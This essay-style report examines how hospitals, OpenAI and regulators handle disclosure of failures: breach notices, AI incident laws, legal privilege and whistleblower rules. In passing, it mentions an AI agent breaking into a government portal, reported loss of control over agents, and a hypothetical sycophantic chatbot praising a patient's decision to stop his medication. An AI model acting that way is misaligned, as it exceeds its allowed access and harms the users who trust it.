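Hospitals elsewhere copied the approach, calling their versions communication-and-resolution programmes. *Outcomes in Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason for Optimism About Communication-and-Resolution Programs* (Mello and colleagues, 2017) followed cases at four hospitals. In 91 per cent of them the injury did not meet the criteria for compensation, so in most conversations the hospital discussed what had happened without offering money. Only 5 per cent of cases led to a claim or a lawsuit. When the hospitals did pay, the median payment was $75,000.

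*Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (2018), by Kachalia and another team, compared the Massachusetts hospitals with similar ones. This is a stronger design than Michigan's, because a general decline in claims should show up in both groups. Some of the hospitals had better trends in new claims and legal costs after they adopted the programme. Other measures did not change significantly, and no hospital did worse. The gains were much smaller than Michigan's, and the safest conclusion from the research is that hospitals can be open with patients without paying more.

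### Apology, explanation and redress

Many American states passed laws that stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court, in the hope that doctors would apologise more and patients would sue less. McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi (2019), in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough*, tested this with eight years of insurance data on 90 per cent of the country's doctors in one specialty. The laws made no substantial difference for surgeons, but for doctors who did not regularly operate, they raised both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment.

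A likely reason is that patients usually know when an operation has gone wrong, but may not notice a late diagnosis or a badly chosen drug until the doctor apologises for it. They then learn from the apology that they have a case, without being offered any compensation. But the study measured the effect of the laws and did not observe who apologised or how well.

Its result does not contradict Michigan's, because the hospital did three different things and the laws encourage only one of them:

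- In an apology, someone with the authority to speak for the organisation expresses regret and accepts responsibility.
- An explanation tells the affected party what happened, why, and what the organisation still does not know.
- Redress is an attempt to repair the harm, with money, treatment, a corrected record or practical help.

An apology that only expresses sympathy, such as "we are sorry this happened to you", may be worse than none when the reader knows who caused the harm. In *Apologies and Legal Settlement*, Robbennolt (2003) asked people to imagine that a cyclist had injured them and offered to settle. 52 per cent were inclined to accept when he didn't apologise, 73 per cent when he apologised and took responsibility, and 35 per cent when he only expressed sympathy. Reactions to imagined injuries are weak evidence about real ones, and the pattern may depend on how clearly the other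 side was at fault.

AI companies have mostly offered one of the three at a time. Sam Altman apologized to Tumbler Ridge, and Anthropic explained the three server bugs to Claude's users.

### What carries over to AI services

AI developers can immediately apply the plainest lesson from Cruise by stating the worst known fact in the first paragraph of a notice and checking that the recipient has understood it. A link to logs, a long technical report or a recording is not a substitute. Developers should also send corrections to everyone who received their earlier statements. On 3 October, Cruise's staff had several chances to call the DMV back but took none of them.

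An AI developer could follow Michigan's hospitals by deciding in advance how it will respond to failures. It could publish a rule that it will tell users about any fault that may have led them into a serious decision, whether or not it considers itself to blame, and that it will pay compensation if it ignored its own safety standards. Managers in the middle of a crisis would then find it harder to decide, as Cruise's did, to share nothing more unless forced to.

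Software companies may find disclosure harder than hospitals do. Luu, who summarised the Cruise report on his blog, argues that the behaviour it condemns is normal in the technology industry, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large firms. That is one person's opinion, but it is consistent with the cases in which companies waited for users, journalists or a prime minister to reveal their failures.

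Other parts of Michigan's method depend on conditions that a chatbot company lacks. A hospital knows who the patient is, can examine the injury, and can ask other doctors whether the care was reasonable. A developer may know that its model gave dangerous advice without knowing who followed it, and may have deleted the conversations. Some of the people harmed, such as the women whose photographs Grok altered, may never have used the service. AI developers also have no settled standard of reasonable care for judging a bad answer.

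Telling many people about an error is easier than it seems. Suppose that a chatbot with 50 million users gives wrong advice about medicines to 1 in 5,000 of them, or 10,000 people. Talking to each of them for an hour would take about six employees a year. But the company could send all 10,000 a short message that describes the error and asks anyone who acted on the advice to reply. If 300 do, one employee could speak to them all in about eight weeks, investigate each case as a hospital would, and make offers where the company was at fault. The message has to be discreet, since someone else in the household may read it, and it will miss people who do not realise that the advice hurt them.

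The financial argument for candour is weaker for AI companies. A hospital patient who wakes up with an unexpected injury already has a reason to call a lawyer, so the hospital may save money by reaching her first. Someone who took bad advice from a chatbot may never connect it with the harm that followed, and a notice could prompt a claim she would not otherwise have made, much as a doctor's apology did for patients who had not known of an error. Developers therefore cannot count on savings like Michigan's, and leaving people uninformed costs them least when those people are least likely to discover the harm themselves.

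## What the law requires providers to tell the people affected

A company that expects to lose money by telling people about a failure may tell them only if the law makes it. Laws on incidents can impose three separate duties:

- Reporting: the company sends an account to an authority, which often keeps it confidential.
- Publishing: the company makes information available to anyone who looks for it.
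- Notifying: the company sends a message directly to each affected party.

Data protection law requires providers to report breaches to regulators and to tell the people affected. The new laws on AI incidents mostly require only the report to regulators. As a result, someone whose passport scan leaks from a chatbot company has a stronger legal claim to be told than someone the chatbot persuaded to stop taking her medicine.

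### When a data breach requires a notice

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, applies when a security breach destroys, loses, alters or exposes personal data. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.

Article 33 requires the controller to report a breach to the authorities without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the report is late, the controller must explain the delay. The controller may supply the information in stages, so an unfinished investigation does not justify missing the deadline.

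*Article 34 Communication of a personal data breach to the data subject* requires the controller to tell individuals about a breach "without undue delay", in clear and plain language, when it is likely to put them at high risk. The article sets no number of hours. The notice must describe the breach and its likely consequences, name a contact, and explain what the controller is doing about it. It doesn't have to state what the controller still doesn't know.

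If a clinic emails a list of appointments to the wrong colleague, who deletes it unread, the clinic probably doesn't have to report it to anyone. If the list goes to a stranger, the clinic should probably tell the authority. If that list also shows which patients have HIV, the clinic must tell the patients too. A controller doesn't have to tell individuals if encryption made the data unreadable, if the controller has since removed the high risk, or if individual notices would take disproportionate effort. In the last case, the controller must make a public announcement instead.

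The European Commission proposed looser rules in its draft Digital Omnibus of November 2025. Controllers would report only high-risk breaches to authorities and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. Osborne Clarke's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) shows the proposed changes marked up on the text of the GDPR. The 72-hour rule was in force during both breaches described below.

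### The ChatGPT leak of March 2023

At 1 am Pacific time on 20 March 2023, OpenAI made a change to a server, and ChatGPT began showing some users other people's data. A user reported the problem at 7.50 am. The company took ChatGPT offline, and the exposure ended at about 10 am.

OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains the fault. ChatGPT kept user information in a fast temporary store, and its servers shared a pool of connections to that store. Each connection had one queue for requests and another for answers. If one user's request was cancelled after it had entered the request queue, the answer could stay in the answer queue and go to the next person who used the connection. Usually the answer was the wrong type of data and that person got an error message, but sometimes the type matched and they saw the first user's details.

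The system cause had two parts. There was a bug in redis-py, a free software library that OpenAI had not written, and it did damage because a change OpenAI made had caused a surge of cancelled requests. OpenAI blamed the library in the first sentence of its account and mentioned its own change only at the end of the technical explanation.

Some users could see the titles of another person's chats and possibly the first message of a new chat. The leak may also have exposed the payment information of 1.2 per cent of the paying ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active in those nine hours. This included names, email and payment addresses, and the type, expiry date and last four digits of credit cards, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed very few people's details had reached a stranger, because the stranger would have had to open a misdirected email or a particular account page.

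On 24 March, four days after the incident, OpenAI emailed the potentially affected subscribers and published its explanation. This was quick, and the post is specific and contains an apology. But OpenAI did not say how many people's chat titles were exposed, and it mentioned notifying individuals only about payment information. An exposed title such as "Telling my wife about the diagnosis" could do more harm than the last four digits of a card.

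### What Italy's regulator held

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of the leak from the press. OpenAI had reported it to the Irish regulator on 23 March, within 72 hours. The company was about to open a subsidiary in Ireland and assumed that the Irish regulator would pass the report on, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

A company established in an EU country deals mainly with that country's data protection authority, while a company with no establishment in the EU has to deal with the authority of every EU country where it affects people. OpenAI did not yet have an EU establishment, and 440 of the people potentially affected were in Italy, so the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, held that OpenAI should have reported the leak to it directly.

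In its charges, the Garante suggested that OpenAI had in effect admitted a high risk by notifying its users, since Article 34 requires notice only when the risk is high. OpenAI replied that the risk was low and that it had notified them voluntarily. The final decision found a violation of Article 33 and did not rely on the supposed admission. Still, a lawyer who read the charges might advise a client not to notify anyone unless the law clearly required it.

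The Garante announced a fine of €15 million in December 2024:

- €9 million for failings over the legal basis for training, privacy information and the protection of children
- €5.68 million for failing to run a public information campaign as ordered
- €320,000 for not reporting the leak

The unreported leak therefore accounted for about 2 per cent of the total fine. The Garante considered it a minor violation because few people were affected, the data were of an ordinary kind, and OpenAI had fixed the bug quickly and told at least one regulator. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reports that OpenAI called the fine disproportionate.

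A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The Irish regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU establishment in February 2024, nine months before the Garante's decision, so the court ruled that the Garante should have handed the case to Ireland. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, which concerned jurisdiction. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that the ruling "overturns the substance" of the decision.

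The court did not decide whether OpenAI should have reported the leak to Italy in 2023. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations. The Garante has "temporarily" removed the decision from its website, so the most detailed official account of the leak is now available only in copies elsewhere. For a company with no establishment in the EU, the safe course is still to report to every country where people are affected.

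### The Mixpanel breach of November 2025

OpenAI used a company called Mixpanel to analyse how people used the website for its API, which lets developers build OpenAI's models into their own products. On 9 November 2025 Mixpanel discovered that an attacker had copied data from its systems. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Mixpanel told OpenAI soon afterwards but did not hand over the affected dataset until 25 November. OpenAI announced the breach the next day and began to notify those affected.

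Under the GDPR, a supplier that processes data for a controller must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay. The controller then has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to report it to the regulator. If OpenAI became aware when it received the dataset, its deadline was 28 November. If Mixpanel's first message was clear enough to make OpenAI aware sooner, the deadline could have passed about two weeks earlier. OpenAI did not publish the date of that message or mention any report to a regulator.

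OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) said that the attacker might have names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers, but that other data, including chats, passwords and payment details, was safe. It warned that criminals might use the data to write convincing fake emails, explained how to recognise a genuine message from OpenAI, and told people they did not need to change their passwords. Unlike the 2023 post, it did not say how many people were affected or apologise. OpenAI stressed that its own systems had not been breached, which was true, although it had chosen Mixpanel as a supplier and given it the data.

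The original notice, which OODA Loop's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* reproduces, also wrongly stated that "users of ChatGPT and other products were not impacted". News reports such as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI API Users Hit With Third-Party Security Breach* repeated this. On 19 December, 23 days after the announcement, OpenAI added that the breach had affected a limited number of ChatGPT users, including some who had asked its help centre for support.

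OpenAI wrote that it had notified these people along with everyone else. But a ChatGPT user who received the email in November and checked it against OpenAI's website would have read that ChatGPT users were unaffected. The same page warned of fake emails, so she could reasonably have concluded that the genuine notice was fake.

OpenAI put the correction at the top of the page but called it a "clarification". It explained that the post had originally referred to "API users" and quoted the sentence it had added. It did not mention that it had removed a sentence that ruled out any effect on ChatGPT users.

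California, OpenAI's home state, would probably not have required individual notices in either case. Its breach law covers only listed types of data, such as a social security number, medical information, or a card number together with a code that gives access to the account. Names, email addresses and the last four digits of a card don't qualify. Since January 2026, companies have had to notify people within 30 days when the law applies.

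### Whom the AI laws require companies to tell

AI incident laws use different triggers. The deadlines in this table generally run from the time the company learns of the incident.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
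| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Similar harms involving a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk, or a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for infrastructure; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; some kinds of deception by a model against its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | 1 January 2026 |
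| New York, RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |

The dates for Article 73 follow from changes to the AI Act that entered into force in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that these changes postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The earlier date covers systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit, and the later date covers AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it has little effect until the rules for those systems apply.

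The code of practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they are meeting the binding duty in Article 55, which sets no deadline beyond "without undue delay". Companies that sign the code also promise to update their report at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

Every recipient in the table is a public authority. California and New York also require the largest developers to publish their safety policies and information about new models, but not an account of each incident. Starting in 2027, California's emergency office will issue an anonymized yearly summary of incidents.

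Two other provisions of the AI Act come closest to addressing individuals. Organisations that use certain high-risk systems to make decisions about people must tell them so, and people can ask for an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them. A loan applicant rejected by a faulty program could ask for an explanation, but she would first have to suspect a problem. The Act does not require anyone to tell her when the bank discovers the fault.

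The triggers can also leave out serious events. In California, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An agent that breaks into a government portal, as OpenAI's did in Australia, would not meet that part of the definition.

### A harmful answer that leaks nothing

Suppose a man with epilepsy tells a chatbot that he feels well and wants to stop taking his tablets. An update has made the model too agreeable, and it praises his decision. He stops, has a seizure on the stairs and breaks his hip. The developer later finds that the same version encouraged 4,000 other people to stop taking prescribed medicines. The main laws would apply as follows:

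- GDPR: nobody lost or exposed any personal data, so Articles 33 and 34 do not apply.
- AI Act, Article 73: a general chatbot does not become a high-risk system because someone asks it about medicine. If the developer had sold it as a medical device, Article 73 could require a report to an authority once it applies.
- AI Act, Article 55, and the code: if the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, the developer may have to report the injury to the AI Office within 15 days of learning that its model was involved.
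- California and New York: nobody stole the weights, the model did not escape control, and bad medical advice is not among the catastrophic risks. That would be true even if 60 people had broken bones.

None of these laws requires the developer to tell the man or the other 4,000, some of whom may still be off their medicines. If the chatbot had shown their prescriptions to strangers, the developer would almost certainly have had to write to all those in Europe.

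The man could still sue, but a lawsuit comes only after the harm. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI failed to warn people about its product, and a court may decide that developers have a general duty to warn.

European product safety law has a better model for such a duty. When a company recalls a dangerous product or issues a safety warning, the General Product Safety Regulation requires it to directly notify every affected consumer it can identify. Lawyers disagree about how far this covers standalone software. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT in April 2025, much as a company would recall a product, but it told users through blog posts.

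Requiring a notice for every bad answer would produce far too many notices. The GDPR addresses this problem for data breaches by requiring companies to tell the people affected only when a breach is likely to put them at high risk. A similar law for AI could require notices only when a developer knows that a particular fault gave many people dangerous advice and can identify those people.

### How legal privilege affects reviews

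American law has two protections that can limit what a company's internal review reveals in court. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and the work-product doctrine covers material that a company prepares because it expects litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts, so an engineer who saw an alert can be made to say so under oath, even if she told the company's lawyers about it in private.

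To get this protection, companies often let lawyers run the investigation. The lawyers hire the technical experts, decide what the experts write down and limit who reads it. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers, investigators and insurers about data breaches and found that lawyers often tell investigators not to make recommendations or to avoid a written report altogether. A blameless review needs a written report with recommendations.

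Courts have made the conflict worse. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One, an American bank, to hand over a consultant's report on a theft of customer data, because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit and had shared this one with about 50 employees and four regulators. A cautious lawyer would conclude that a review is safer from disclosure when fewer colleagues learn from it.

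Companies can reduce the damage by running two inquiries. One team establishes what happened and how to fix it, expecting others to read its report, while a second team advises the lawyers. A federal court accepted this arrangement after criminals stole card data from the retailer Target in 2013. Running two inquiries costs more and means questioning some witnesses twice, but it gives engineers a document they can use. A company can also give up its privilege, as Cruise did when it published its law firm's report.

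Under American law, a plaintiff generally can't use a repair made after an accident as proof that the company had been negligent. This rule makes it fairly safe for OpenAI to announce new monitors, but it doesn't protect an account of why staff ignored a warning. That may help explain why AI companies publish so much more about their fixes than about their decisions.

A new European product liability directive explicitly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Companies could therefore face more legal risk from missing or withheld records than from an unflattering review.

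### Protection for employees who speak up

Employees may know about an incident that their company has not reported. California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who warn of a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

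The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A product manager who discovered that 4,000 people had received bad medical advice would not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a breach of the law, but the company might not be breaking any law by not telling those people.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects a wider range of people, including contractors and job applicants, but it too protects them only if they report a breach of the rules. Neither system offers much protection to someone who thinks the company owes its users an explanation that no law requires.

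### Confidential reports and public ones

The main argument for confidentiality is that people report more when the report can't be used against them, which is also the reasoning behind NASA's programme for pilots. In 2005 Congress gave American hospitals similar protection by making the safety analyses they send to specialist organisations privileged. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record, so a hospital can't hide an overdose by putting it in a safety report. Confidentiality also keeps attackers from reading about flaws that nobody has repaired.

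SB 53 follows this approach by exempting incident reports from California's public records law. The state can compare reports from several developers and notice a problem that each developer thinks only it has. This works only if the state has enough skilled staff to read the reports, which outsiders can't easily check.

The case for publishing incidents is that other people need the information too. Rival developers can look for the same fault, researchers can test the company's explanation, and customers can decide whether to keep using the product. OpenAI has not published most of the incidents in which it reportedly lost control of its agents, so nobody outside the company can judge whether they were trivial.

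Confidentiality is easiest to defend for near misses, because no victim is waiting for an explanation. Once an AI system has harmed someone, a confidential report to the authorities may help protect other people, but the injured person learns nothing from it.

The US National Transportation Safety Board publishes its conclusions about the cause of a crash, but the law bars anyone from using them as evidence in a suit for damages. Families can read why the aircraft crashed and can still use the facts investigators collected to sue. With a similar rule for AI, a developer's lawyers would have much less reason to object to the developer telling an outside board why its staff allowed a dangerous test to continue, or to the board publishing its conclusions.
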